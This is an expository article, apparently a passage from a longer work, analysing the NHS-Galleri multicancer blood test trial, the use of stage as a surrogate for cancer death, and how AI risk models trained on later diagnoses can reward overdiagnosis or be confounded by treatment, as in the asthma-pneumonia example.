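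Doctors classify most cancers by stage, from stage I (small and confined to one place) to stage IV (spread to distant parts of the body). Stage III cancers have usually reached nearby tissue or lymph nodes. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* (Sasieni, Swanton and Neal, 2025) summarises an earlier study of patients whose cancer had already been diagnosed. Galleri detected 17% of stage I cancers, 40% of stage II, 77% of stage III and 90% of stage IV. It gave a false positive in only 0.5% of people without cancer.

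### The trial missed its main goal

NHS-Galleri, a trial funded by GRAIL, enrolled about 142,000 people in England aged 50 to 77. Everyone gave three blood samples, a year apart. The laboratory tested the samples from half of the participants and stored the rest. Participants learned which group they were in only if they tested positive, so most had no reason to change their behaviour.

The primary endpoint was the number of late-stage (stage III or IV) cancers among 12 types that cause about two thirds of cancer deaths in England. These include lung, bowel, pancreatic and ovarian cancer, but not breast or prostate cancer. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Does screening with the Galleri test in the NHS reduce the likelihood* (2021), the investigators would first test for a significant fall in these 12 types. If they found one, they would test all cancers except prostate,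 and if that also showed a significant fall, they would test all cancers. Fixing the order stops investigators from trying several comparisons and reporting the best one.

The first comparison failed. Doctors diagnosed 706 late-stage cancers in the Galleri group and 688 in the control group, according to the oncologist Gilberto Lopes. GRAIL's figures for each round show how the Galleri group differed from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals:

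| 12 chosen cancers | Stages III and IV together | Stage IV alone |
|---|---|---|
| First round | +19% (−2% to +43%) | −9% (−29% to +18%) |
| Second round | −5% (−23% to +17%) | −22% (−43% to +6%) |
| Third round | −12% (−27% to +7%) | −26% (−43% to −5%) |
| All rounds | +3% (−8% to +14%), primary endpoint | −14% (−26% to −0.2%), secondary endpoint |

Diagnoses at stages I and II, also a secondary result, rose by 16%. ecancer's *ASCO 2026* (2026) reports that diagnoses at stages I, II and III together rose by 19%, so those at stage III must have risen by more than 19%. The stage III increase, mostly in the first round, cancelled out the fall in stage IV.

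GRAIL gives two explanations for the rise in stage III diagnoses. The first is that screening caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV. The second is that it found other stage III cancers early, while the matching cancers in the control group were still undiagnosed. Richard Houlston, a cancer geneticist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*, calls the first "entirely speculative". More follow-up can test the second, because if it is right, late-stage diagnoses in the control group should catch up. According to NHS-Galleri's *What happens next?* (2026), the researchers will repeat the stage analysis in 2027 with another 12 months of data.

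### Where the 237 extra cancers came from

Counts for all cancers show how much the test brought diagnoses forward. The totals and the numbers of cancers found by screening come from ecancer, and the other figures are calculated by subtraction.

| All cancers | Galleri group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by screening | 1,173 | 290 | +883 |
| Found in other ways | 2,464 | 3,110 | −646 |
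| Total | 3,637 | 3,400 | +237 |

Screening found 883 more cancers in the Galleri group, and doctors found 646 fewer through symptoms, emergencies and other routes. About 73% of the extra detections were therefore cancers that would have surfaced during the trial anyway. In the Swedish mammography trial MASAI, there were 76 extra detections but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The two trials differ in length and in the cancers they covered, but on this measure Galleri's extra detections look much less like overdiagnosis than MASAI's.

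Follow-up ended a year after the last blood sample, so the remaining 237 cancers include any that would have caused symptoms later, such as 18 months after that sample, as well as any that would never have caused symptoms. As in the prostate trials, excess incidence at this point overstates overdiagnosis. This surplus is 27% of the extra screen-detected cancers, and with chance alone taken into account, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%.

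Sasieni, Swanton and Neal plan to separate the two by testing the blood that control participants who later developed cancer gave at the start of the trial. They can then track the excess incidence over time only among people whose first sample was positive.

Leaving out cancers that the first test could not have detected removes much of the random variation. With about 7,000 cancers in the trial, the difference in cancer counts between the groups has a standard error of about 84. If 1,000 of those cancers were in people whose first sample tested positive, counting only those would reduce the standard error to about 32, and a much smaller amount of overdiagnosis would be detectable.

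### When stage can stand in for death

Even for the 646 cancers found sooner, the test helped only if earlier treatment worked better. NHS-Galleri used late-stage cancer as a surrogate endpoint for death from cancer. Sasieni, Swanton and Neal estimate that a trial designed around deaths would have needed 50% more people and another three to four years. They argue that both the test and the treatments might have changed by then.

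In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can be trusted: a test for an effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. His central condition is that the treatment has no effect on the outcome except through the surrogate. Let Z be the group a person is assigned to, S the stage of any cancer diagnosed, and D death from cancer. The condition is then

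P(D|S,Z) = P(D|S).

Once we know the stage of a person's cancer, knowing whether they were screened should not change our estimate of their chance of dying. For example, a patient with stage II bowel cancer must have the same prognosis whether a blood test or a stomach ache led to the diagnosis.

Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, model what happens when the condition holds and when it fails. Their assumptions for bowel cancer are that 65% of patients with advanced disease die of it, compared with 20% of those with early disease. Suppose a control group has 1,000 cancers of each kind. That makes 650 + 200 = 850 deaths. Now suppose screening catches 200 of the advanced cancers at an early stage:

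- If those 200 patients gain the prognosis of early disease, there are 800 × 0.65 + 1,200 × 0.20 = 760 deaths, a fall of 11%.
- If they keep the prognosis of advanced disease, there are still 850 deaths.

Advanced cancer falls by 20% in both cases, so we cannot distinguish them by counting advanced cancers. The tumours may be so aggressive that they kill even when doctors find them early, a possibility known as "born to be bad".

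Overdiagnosis also violates the condition, because harmless tumours lower the death rate among screened patients with early-stage disease. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy therefore leave overdiagnosed cancers out of their formula. Investigators can limit the problem by counting late-stage cancers among everyone in the trial instead of calculating their share of diagnoses. If a test adds 1,000 diagnoses of harmless stage I cancers, the late-stage share falls, but the late-stage count does not. Harmless cancers can also raise the number of early-stage diagnoses, so the 16% rise in NHS-Galleri is weak evidence of benefit by itself.

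Prentice's condition is hard to check directly. Screening affects who is diagnosed at stage II, so randomisation no longer ensures that the stage II patients in the two groups are alike. Researchers have instead examined whether past trials with larger falls in late-stage cancer also had larger falls in deaths.

### What past trials show

*Cancer Stage Compared With Mortality as End Points in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Feng, Zahed and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2024) analyzed 39 screening trials. For each type of cancer, it fitted a line relating the fall in deaths to the fall in late-stage cancer. A slope of 1 would mean that the two fall at the same rate. The slope was 1.15 for ovarian cancer, 0.75 for lung, 0.40 for colorectal, 0.28 for breast and −3.58 for prostate. The paper concluded that late-stage incidence may be a suitable replacement for deaths in some cancers but is not in others.

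A surrogate can still qualify with a slope below 1. In the bowel example, the condition held even though a 20% fall in advanced disease gave only an 11% fall in deaths. But the same fall in late-stage cancer can avert many more deaths in one disease than in another. In the prostate trials, the relationship is probably too weak to estimate, since the slope, taken literally, would mean that preventing late-stage cancer increases deaths. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency also describes the relationship as weak (IARC, 2024). These differences matter for a test like Galleri because the primary endpoint adds up 12 diseases, and the number of deaths averted depends on which of them account for the change.

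Other researchers have read similar evidence more favourably. Dai, Luebeck and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at GRAIL, found a strong association between screening's effect on late-stage cancer and its effect on deaths across 33 trials. The largest analysis, *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Brentnall, Duffy and colleagues, 2025), covered 57 trials and found a correlation of 0.69 between the two effects. The correlation was 0.91 for lung cancer, 0.79 for breast and 0.58 for bowel. The liver cancer trials were an exception, because even patients diagnosed at stage I had very poor survival.

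However, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy later showed that these correlations cannot establish whether stage is a valid surrogate for cancer death. They simulated trials in which stage was a perfect surrogate and trials in which it was useless, because screening reduced advanced cancer without preventing any deaths. The average correlation was 0.61 with the perfect surrogate and 0.41 with the useless one. The useless surrogate's correlation for lung cancer was 0.67, higher than the perfect surrogate's 0.58 for breast cancer.

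A useless surrogate can correlate with deaths because of chance differences between groups. If a screened group happens to include fewer people destined to develop advanced cancer, it will have fewer advanced cancers and fewer deaths even if the screening has no effect. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy recommend checking the causal assumptions instead. For example, researchers could run the blood test on patients when they are diagnosed in the ordinary way and see whether those who test positive die sooner than others at the same stage.

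### Should stage IV count alone?

GRAIL and some oncologists now argue that the fall in stage IV cancers is the result that matters, because survival differs so much between stages III and IV. In England, five-year survival for colorectal cancer is 64.2% at stage III and 11.0% at stage IV. For oesophageal cancer, it is 24.7% and 6.2%. Finding a cancer at stage III instead of stage IV could therefore save a life, but it does not change the combined count of the two stages. Lopes considers the combined count the wrong primary endpoint for such tests and wants future trials to count deaths or, at a minimum, stage IV cancers. He also points out that emergency diagnoses fell by 25%, which would be hard to attribute to overdiagnosis because harmless tumours rarely cause emergencies.

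The argument again assumes that people whose cancer is found at an earlier stage gain the usual prognosis for that stage. If 100 people move from stage IV to stage III colorectal cancer and this holds, about 64 of them are alive after five years instead of 11. If screening only found their disease a little sooner, some of the apparent gain is lead time, and the number of deaths may hardly change. In a discouraging precedent, the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening found significantly fewer stage IV cancers but no reduction in deaths from ovarian cancer. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy reply that this does not prove that stage is an invalid surrogate for deaths, because a trial can have enough cases to detect a change in stage but too few to detect the resulting change in deaths.

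Changing the measure after seeing the results is a separate problem. Nitzan Rosenfeld, the director of the Barts Cancer Institute, finds several of the results encouraging but warns of "moving the goal posts". With two definitions of late-stage cancer, three rounds and 12 diseases, an investigator can make dozens of comparisons, and some will look favourable by chance. The stage IV result barely reached statistical significance, with an interval that ended at −0.2%. Because the primary comparison had failed, this result does not count as confirmed under the planned sequence of tests.

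GRAIL describes stage IV as a secondary endpoint chosen in advance. The registry entry first listed it separately in April 2026, after GRAIL had announced the main result, but according to a note in the entry, the edit clarified existing plans and left the protocol unchanged. The primary endpoint did not change, since Sasieni, Swanton and Neal had already given it as stages III and IV together in 2025. They also wrote that, if people kept attending, a negative result would mean annual Galleri screening had at most a modest benefit.

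Lopes sees the growing reduction in stage IV cancers across the three rounds, from 9% to 22% to 26%, as a sign of a real effect. But the intervals overlap so much that a difference this large between the first and third rounds could easily arise by chance (p is about 0.26 on a rough calculation). GRAIL's point that later rounds better represent a long-running programme is reasonable, because the first round also finds cancers that have built up over years. That makes the third-round result promising, but it needs confirmation.

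Before the results showed a missed endpoint, Gogebakan, Lange and colleagues (2025) used an independent model in *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* to predict that the trial might reduce late-stage cancer by 6 to 23% over three years and cancer deaths by 6 to 9% over five. The interval for the 12 chosen cancers excludes a reduction in late-stage diagnoses of more than 8%, so only the bottom of the late-stage forecast, 6 to 8%, remains plausible for them. The investigators plan to report cancer deaths up to five and eight years after randomisation.

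### Do dangerous tumours give the strongest signal?

Galleri may be less prone to overdiagnosis than mammography because it detects DNA released by tumours. Tumours release more DNA if they are large, if their cells divide and die quickly, or if their genomes are unstable, and tumours with these traits tend to be more dangerous. Sasieni, Swanton and Neal therefore expect the test to miss many harmless cancers, even though GRAIL trained the classifier on diagnoses. This would be the favourable case described earlier, in which the people with the strongest signs of disease also have the most dangerous disease.

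The evidence so far fits this. In the earlier study of diagnosed patients, Galleri detected 80% of stage II lung cancers but only 5% of stage II prostate cancers. It also had low sensitivity for thyroid cancer, low-grade prostate cancer and hormone-sensitive breast cancers that mammography had found. In PATHFINDER, a smaller study of people without known cancer, the test led to 36 cancer diagnoses. Another 86 cancers appeared within a year among people with negative results. Other screening tests found 38 of these 86 cancers, and only nine of the 86 were stage III or IV.

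These results describe the cancers the test misses, so they are only indirect evidence about the ones it finds. Many of the 86 missed cancers could still become dangerous. Sasieni, Swanton and Neal accept that the test could overdiagnose some blood cancers. The surplus of 237 in NHS-Galleri is a more direct check, but its size will be informative only after the control group has had time to catch up.

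The same biology makes stage a less trustworthy surrogate. If the test mainly detects aggressive tumours, the stage II cancers it finds may be deadlier than other stage II cancers, and early treatment may help those patients less than their stage suggests. Sasieni, Swanton and Neal report that cancers Galleri can detect have a worse prognosis, stage for stage, than those it cannot, but that patients with detectable cancers survive no less well than the average for the same stage in American cancer registries, which include both kinds. That makes the "born to be bad" explanation less likely, but the evidence comes from patients with diagnosed cancer and cannot show how much patients gain when the test finds their tumours sooner.

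### PATHFINDER 2 and the word "early"

GRAIL applied for US approval of Galleri in January 2026, using data from NHS-Galleri and from PATHFINDER 2, a North American study. Mogensen, in *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle on track to FDA*, reports that PATHFINDER 2 had more than 35,000 participants and that Galleri correctly predicted where the cancer began in about 91% of cases. According to ABC News' *Grail's cancer blood test faces high-stakes FDA review* (2026), 287 people had a positive result and doctors diagnosed cancer in 173 of them. This predictive value of 60% is high for a screening test, but the study had no control group, so it could not show whether the test reduced late-stage cancer or caused overdiagnosis.

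The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests in the United States, put the application to a panel of ten voting advisers on 23 September 2026. They voted unanimously that Galleri was safe and six to four that it was effective. They voted seven to two, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks.

GRAIL had submitted results from only the first year of the English trial. In that round, late-stage cancers in the 12 chosen types were 19% more common in the Galleri group, though chance could explain the difference. The larger falls in stage IV cancers came later. ABC News notes that the FDA's review did not mention the missed primary endpoint. GRAIL had changed the test since both studies, so it ran the new version on frozen blood samples from the participants.

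FDA staff had asked the panel to discuss whether Galleri found enough early-stage cancers for GRAIL to market it for "early detection". The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026) reports that the panel called for removing "early" from the claims, and that the agency would not consider clinical benefit in its decision. So the vote on effectiveness was presumably about how well the test detects cancer, not whether it prevents deaths.

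The dispute arises partly because "early" has two meanings. Galleri finds cancers earlier than they would otherwise have been found, as the 646 fewer diagnoses by other routes indicate. It is less clear that it finds them at an early stage, since it misses most stage I cancers, and stage III diagnoses rose more than those at stages I and II. In describing its evidence, GRAIL counts stages I to III as "earlier cancer detection", but a patient who hears "early" may reasonably expect a tumour that is still small and curable.

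Americans can already buy the test, usually for $700 or more, and approval could lead Medicare and private insurers to pay for it. The FDA does not have to follow its advisers. In September, *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (Disabled World, 2026), which carries GRAIL's announcement, reported that a final decision was expected in the coming months. The agency does not appear to have announced one by early December.

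## Models trained on what happened later: diagnosis, progression or death

Developers can label each scan with what happened to the person in the following years, whereas GRAIL trained on cancers that doctors had already found. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this with Mirai and Sybil. Mirai uses mammograms to estimate a woman's risk of being diagnosed with breast cancer over the next five years, and Sybil uses CT scans of the lungs to estimate the risk of a lung cancer diagnosis over six. Using later outcomes partly answers Adamson and Welch's objection that a pathologist sees a disease at only one moment, but a later diagnosis still depends on a pathologist's judgment and on someone having decided to look for cancer.

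### How the models learn from follow-up

Each scan gets one label per year, which records whether the person has had a diagnosis by then. Over five years, the labels for three women might look like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed in year 3 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Still free of cancer after year 5 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Moved away after year 2 | no | no | ? | ? | ? |

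To estimate the risk by a given year, the program starts from a baseline, adds an amount for each year up to then, and converts the sum into a probability. The yearly amounts can't be negative, so the estimated risk never falls from one year to the next. Training compares the estimates with the known labels and ignores the question marks, so the record of the woman who moved away, which statisticians call censored, still contributes two years of information.

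Ignoring the unknown years does not bias the model's estimates if the people who leave have the same risk as people with similar scans who stay. But suppose 200 of 1,000 people with similar scans leave, and 4% of them later develop cancer, compared with 2% of those who stay. The model will learn a risk of 2%, although the true risk for the whole group is 2.4%.

Treating patients who die of other causes as censored makes a model overestimate the risk of diagnosis. Suppose half of a group of old men die of heart disease in year 2, and doctors find prostate cancer in 10% of the survivors by year 5. The risk of a diagnosis was 5% for the whole group, but a model that treats the dead men as censored will learn 10%, which would be the risk if nobody died of anything else. This error is serious for studying overdiagnosis, since many tumours are harmless only because the patient dies of something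 else first.

### Accuracy in recent tests

*Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025) compared several lung models on 2,065 participants in a large American screening trial. Sybil had an AUC of 0.94. A newer program had an AUC of 0.98 on the same people and 0.945 on an independent group. Bodard and colleagues, most of whom work for Median Technologies, report that the newer program can identify cancer in slow-growing nodules up to a year before radiologists do. Earlier detection is valuable if the nodule would have become dangerous. But slow-growing tumours are also the most likely to be harmless, and the AUC counts detecting a harmless cancer the same as detecting a dangerous one.

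Breast cancer is harder to predict after a clear mammogram. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) tested ProFound AI on the negative mammograms of 119 Swiss women later diagnosed with interval cancers. This commercial program estimates the risk of a diagnosis within two years. It placed 30 of the women in the highest of its four risk categories and 46 in the second lowest, which covers ordinary levels of risk.

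Three radiologists also re-examined the mammograms and found suspicious signs in 37 of them. The program rated 18 of those 37 women as high-risk, but only 12 of the 82 whose mammograms looked normal even in hindsight. So the program is probably in part detecting cancers that radiologists missed, rather than predicting future ones. ProFound AI separately scores whether cancer is present now. Among the 82 women with normal-looking mammograms, 13% scored 50 or more out of 100, the same share as in a reference group without cancer.

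### More scanning, more positive labels

Let D mean that a person receives a diagnosis during follow-up. For people with the same input x,

P(D|x) = P(H|x) × a(x) + P(harmless disease|x) × b(x),

where a(x) is the chance that doctors diagnose a consequential tumour in that period, and b(x) is the chance that they diagnose a harmless one. Symptoms reveal most consequential tumours sooner or later, so with long follow-up a(x) is close to 1 however little scanning there is. Harmless tumours cause no symptoms, so b(x) depends almost entirely on how often doctors examine people and how closely they look.

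In an invented example, two groups are in equal danger, but doctors scan one far more than the other. A scan finds every tumour, and every consequential tumour causes symptoms within five years unless a scan finds it first.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Consequential tumours | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless tumours | 300 | 300 |
| Share of people scanned | 80% | 20% |
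| Consequential tumours diagnosed | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless tumours diagnosed | 240 | 60 |
| Risk of diagnosis | 3.4% | 1.6% |

A model trained on these diagnoses will predict twice the risk for people in group A if anything in the image reveals their group. The make of the scanner or a mark left by an earlier biopsy might reveal it. A score based only on group membership would have an AUC of 0.59 for diagnosis, although it carries no information about danger.

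The error can also grow when the model is retrained. If the hospital responds to the scores by scanning everyone in group A, diagnoses there rise to 4%, and the next version of the model will learn a larger difference.

In an established screening programme, most later diagnoses come from the next screen. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Norway's programme finds 6.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations and that another 1.8 appear as interval cancers. If the label is "diagnosed by the end of the next screen", about 78% of positive labels come from screening. A model that gives a high score to a woman with a harmless tumour is counted as correct when a radiologist finds that tumour two years later.

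### High scores in women who stayed free of cancer

Martiniussen and colleagues also studied women whom AI rated high-risk but who did not develop cancer. They applied two AI models to about 130,000 Norwegian mammograms from 2008 to 2018 and selected those that both models ranked in the top 5%. From these they drew 120 that two radiologists had judged normal at the time, in women who then had two more negative screens and no cancer for up to six years. They compared these 120 with another 120 high-scoring mammograms on which radiologists had found cancer.

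In the women without cancer, about 70% of the spots the models marked were calcium deposits with no other abnormality, compared with 25% of the cancers. None of these women had a spiculated mass, whereas 29% of the cancers appeared as one. The models' high scores for the women without cancer count as false positives.

However, none of these women had a biopsy. Small calcium deposits are often harmless, but they are a common sign of in situ cancer. Some of the 120 women could have had an in situ cancer that never progressed. Their label would be "no cancer", but if a radiologist had ordered a biopsy, the label would have been "cancer" and the AI's score would have counted as a success.

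The reviewing radiologists judged 93% of the high-scoring mammograms without cancer to be normal when they could compare them with earlier ones, but only 58% when they could not. A spot that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one. Gotkine and Sohrabi (2026) report in *AI-Based Risk Scores From Screening Mammograms Predict Cancer Risk* that AI scores rise over time in women who develop cancer and stay stable in those who do not. A rising score may therefore be a better sign of danger than a high one, although the outcome in that research was again a diagnosis.

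### ScreenTrustMRI and "early detection failure"

A Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, tested what happens when doctors act on such scores. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute offered MRI scans to women who had a clear mammogram but a high score from AISmartDensity, a program they had helped to develop. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, explain that the program averages the scores of three kinds of model:

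- one trained to identify healthy women who will be diagnosed with breast cancer within five years;
- one trained on radiologists' ratings of how difficult normal mammograms are to read, since dense tissue can hide a tumour;
- one trained to distinguish mammograms with a current cancer from normal ones.

Gudmundsson (2026) reports the figures for the whole trial in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*. The program analysed the mammograms of 59,810 women whom radiologists had cleared and rated 4,555 of the women (7.6%) as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the trial. The investigators randomly assigned 663 to be offered an MRI and 652 to ordinary screening, and followed both groups for 27 months.

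The main outcome was "early detection failure", which *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes as an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 4.8 per 1,000 in the MRI group (about 3 women) and 26.1 per 1,000 in the control group (about 17 women). A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Among women the program had rated low-risk, the rate was just under 3 per 1,000.

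Interval cancers fell by 19.4 per 1,000, which accounted for most of the improvement. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence of benefit than a rise in detection. Salim and colleagues report that 559 women had an MRI scan, which found 36 cancers. The MRI group had about 13 fewer interval cancers, a much larger reduction relative to the extra detections than in MASAI.

But early detection failure cannot measure overdiagnosis. A woman with a harmless 8 mm tumour does not count as a failure, whether MRI finds the tumour or it goes undetected in the control group, so MRI could have found 20 more such tumours without changing the result.

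Overdiagnosis can even count as a benefit under this measure. A slow-growing tumour that would never cause symptoms might be 14 mm at the start of the two years and 16 mm at the end. If ordinary screening finds it at the end, the woman's case counts as a failure because of the tumour's size. If MRI finds it at the start, her case does not count as a failure. The diagnosis is needless either way, but MRI appears to have helped her.

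The investigators also seem not to have counted large tumours that the extra MRI found. Of the 36 cancers, three had reached the lymph nodes and about a quarter measured 17 mm or more, so counting those tumours would probably have put the MRI group well above three failures. There is a case for leaving them out, since they would have kept growing without the scan. But part of the fivefold difference then reflects when doctors found the large tumours rather than how many there were.

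To estimate overdiagnosis, the investigators would need to compare the total number of cancers in the two groups over several more screens. Salim and colleagues made a rougher comparison in 2024. They calculated that the population from which the 559 women came would normally have 57 cancers by the end of the next screen, and described the 36 cancers MRI found as 63% of these. That assumes all 36 would otherwise have been diagnosed within about two years, which is the point in question. The tumour types are fairly reassuring, since 30 of the 35 cancers with surgical results were at least partly invasive. But this was the women's first MRI screen, and a first screen tends to find slow-growing tumours that have accumulated over years.

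Evidence from other MRI studies is mixed. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* cites a Dutch trial, DENSE, in which women with very dense breasts had over 80% fewer interval cancers if they had an MRI. That figure leaves out the invited women who declined the scan. Salim and colleagues put the reduction among all invited women at 50%. A study in *JAMA Network Open*, described in AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026), found that MRI detected more early-stage cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce advanced cancer. Overdiagnosis could explain that result, but the study may also have been too small or too short to show a reduction.

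Gudmundsson reports that the Karolinska researchers want longer follow-up to find out whether MRI affects deaths from breast cancer.

### Four labels compared

A developer who wants a label closer to harm than "any diagnosis" could use interval cancers, advanced cancers or deaths. The table's first two rates are from Norway, the third is a rough estimate for all the women in ScreenTrustMRI, and the last is from the control group of the prostate trial ERSPC.

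| Label | How common | Wait | People needed for 1,000 positive labels | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis | 8 per 1,000 | 2 years | 125,000 | Finding whatever doctors will find, including harmless tumours |
| Interval cancer | 1.8 per 1,000 | 2 years | 560,000 | Finding fast-growing tumours and those that radiologists missed |
| Advanced cancer (early detection failure) | About 5 per 1,000 | 27 months | 200,000 | Finding tumours that will surface early, grow large or spread |
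| Death from the cancer | 16 per 1,000 | 23 years | 63,000 | Finding tumours that kill despite treatment |

Interval cancer is probably the best of the labels available within two years, but some interval cancers are not dangerous. Of the 119 in the Swiss study, eight were in situ and 41 were stage I. In situ cancers rarely cause symptoms, so doctors probably found most of those eight because they had some reason to examine the women again. The label also counts a slow-growing but lethal tumour as "no cancer" if the next screen finds it.

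Death from the cancer is the only label in the table that harmless disease never receives, provided that doctors record the cause of death correctly. But a dangerous tumour that surgeons cured gets the same label as a harmless one. And by the time the labels are complete, the scans and tissue samples may be more than 20 years old.

### A prostate tissue model tested against deaths

Old samples can still be useful for testing a model trained on another label. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026) tested GleasonAI, a program trained to reproduce pathologists' grades of prostate cancer. Grades run from 1 to 5 according to how abnormal the tissue looks. The researchers scanned biopsies that Swedish hospitals took between 1998 and 2015 and ran the program on 10,366 tissue samples from 1,028 men. GleasonAI agreed with an expert about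 as well as experienced pathologists agree with one another, and its agreement was nearly as high on the oldest samples as on the newest.

They then compared the program's grades with deaths from prostate cancer in 965 of the men. The table shows the death rate relative to men the program graded 1.

| Program's grade | Relative rate of death from prostate cancer (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No cancer found | 1.22 (0.72 to 2.07) |
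| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.27 (0.90 to 1.80) |
| 5, by subtype | 4.72 to 6.84 |

The death rate was also significantly higher at grades 3 and 4 than at grade 1, and it rose with each grade from 3 to 5. Men with grade 3 died at 1.98 times the rate of men with grade 2 (interval 1.34 to 2.91).

Nearly all these men had confirmed cancer, so the comparison addresses P(H\|Y,x), the chance that a disease is dangerous given that it is present. Most tests of cancer classifiers measure only whether the classifiers find disease. Here a program trained on pathologists' grades ranked the men roughly by how dangerous their cancers were, as we would hope if the grades themselves predict death.

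Ji and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They did not have comparable grades from pathologists for each man, so they could not show whether the program predicts death better than a pathologist does. The researchers who assembled the archive had also chosen about equal numbers of men who died of prostate cancer and men who did not, so these data cannot be used to estimate a man's actual chance of dying. Of the 58 men whose biopsies the program classified as benign, 18 later died of prostate cancer.

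### Progression under active surveillance

Researchers can study diagnosed but untreated tumours in men under active surveillance. A model trained on these men's records has to learn which tumours will change, and finding more cancer does not improve its score.

*TRACE-PCa* (Zeng, Athreya and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 1,221 MRI scans from 424 men with low-risk or moderately low-risk prostate cancer. The model compares a man's latest scan with his first and combines the images with information such as his age and PSA levels. The label was progression, meaning that a repeat biopsy showed grade 3 or higher in a man who had started at grade 1 or 2. This happened in 82 of the men.

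The model's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.58 for a model that used only clinical information. Of the men it flagged, 39% had progressed, against 34% of those radiologists flagged. About 90% of the men it did not flag were stable, but so were 81% of all the men. The model could spare some men a biopsy, since Zeng and colleagues cite studies in which 66 to 90% of repeat biopsies found no progression. But it is far less accurate at predicting progression than the lung models appear to be at predicting diagnoses. Recognising a cancer is probably easier than predicting how it will behave, and 82 cases are few to learn from.

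Recorded progression also depends on how closely doctors look. A biopsy takes only small samples of the prostate, so a later biopsy may find a high-grade area that the first one missed. A man who has three biopsies has more chances to be recorded as progressing in this way than a man who has one.

Prostate cancer, like thyroid tumours, can progress without causing harm. In ProtecT, about a quarter of the monitored men progressed, but only 3.1% died of prostate cancer. Many of the men who progressed may never have been in danger. Others may have survived because doctors treated them when the cancer began to change. The label "alive after 15 years" does not distinguish between the two groups.

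## Hospital risk models: when treatment changes the outcome being predicted

### Cured, or never in danger

When a woman is alive ten years after surgery for a screen-detected cancer, her record does not show whether the operation cured her or the tumour would never have killed her. Statisticians distinguish two potential outcomes for each patient, Y₁ with treatment and Y₀ without it. The woman's record contains only Y₁, but whether she was overdiagnosed depends on Y₀.

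Harmless cases raise the survival rate after diagnosis, as happened in the neuroblastoma screening programmes, and the higher rate can hide poor treatment. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each treat 200 patients whose cancers were found by screening, and no patient dies of anything except cancer.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential cancers | 200 | 100 |
| Harmless cancers | 0 | 100 |
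| Patients cured | 130 | 30 |
| Alive after ten years | 130 (65%) | 130 (65%) |
| Share of consequential cancers cured | 65% | 30% |

Both hospitals report 65% survival, although A cures more than twice as large a share of its dangerous cancers as B does. B's rate matches A's because it includes 100 patients who never needed treatment.

A model trained on B's records to predict who does well after surgery should give its highest scores to patients with harmless tumours. If the hospital then operated only on patients with high scores, it would select the people who need surgery least.

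### Why asthma appeared to protect people with pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and so reach a doctor faster.

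The model had correctly learned the risk for asthmatic patients who receive intensive care, but the project needed an estimate of their risk if doctors sent them home, which is much higher. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, because those patients had received the same care and the asthma rule would have improved the model's AUC.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients because, although they knew how to correct the asthma error, they could not inspect the networks for similar errors that nobody had thought of. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

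Caruana and colleagues later returned to data from the project, covering 14,199 patients of whom 1,542 died. They used a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so doctors can view each contribution as a graph. The model was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, and it learned the asthma rule again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, possibly for the same reason. An expert can repair such a model by deleting a graph or redrawing it.

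This repair depends on doctors recognising that a rule is medically implausible. They can for asthma, but nobody has comparable expectations about a faint texture in a mammogram or a methylation pattern in blood. The data also do not show how much risk the redrawn graph should assign to asthma, so an expert has to estimate it.

Whether the model needs repair depends on how it is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original version correct for insurers, who need to predict what will happen under the usual care. Doctors deciding whether to change that care need a different prediction.

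### How a model can stay accurate while harming patients

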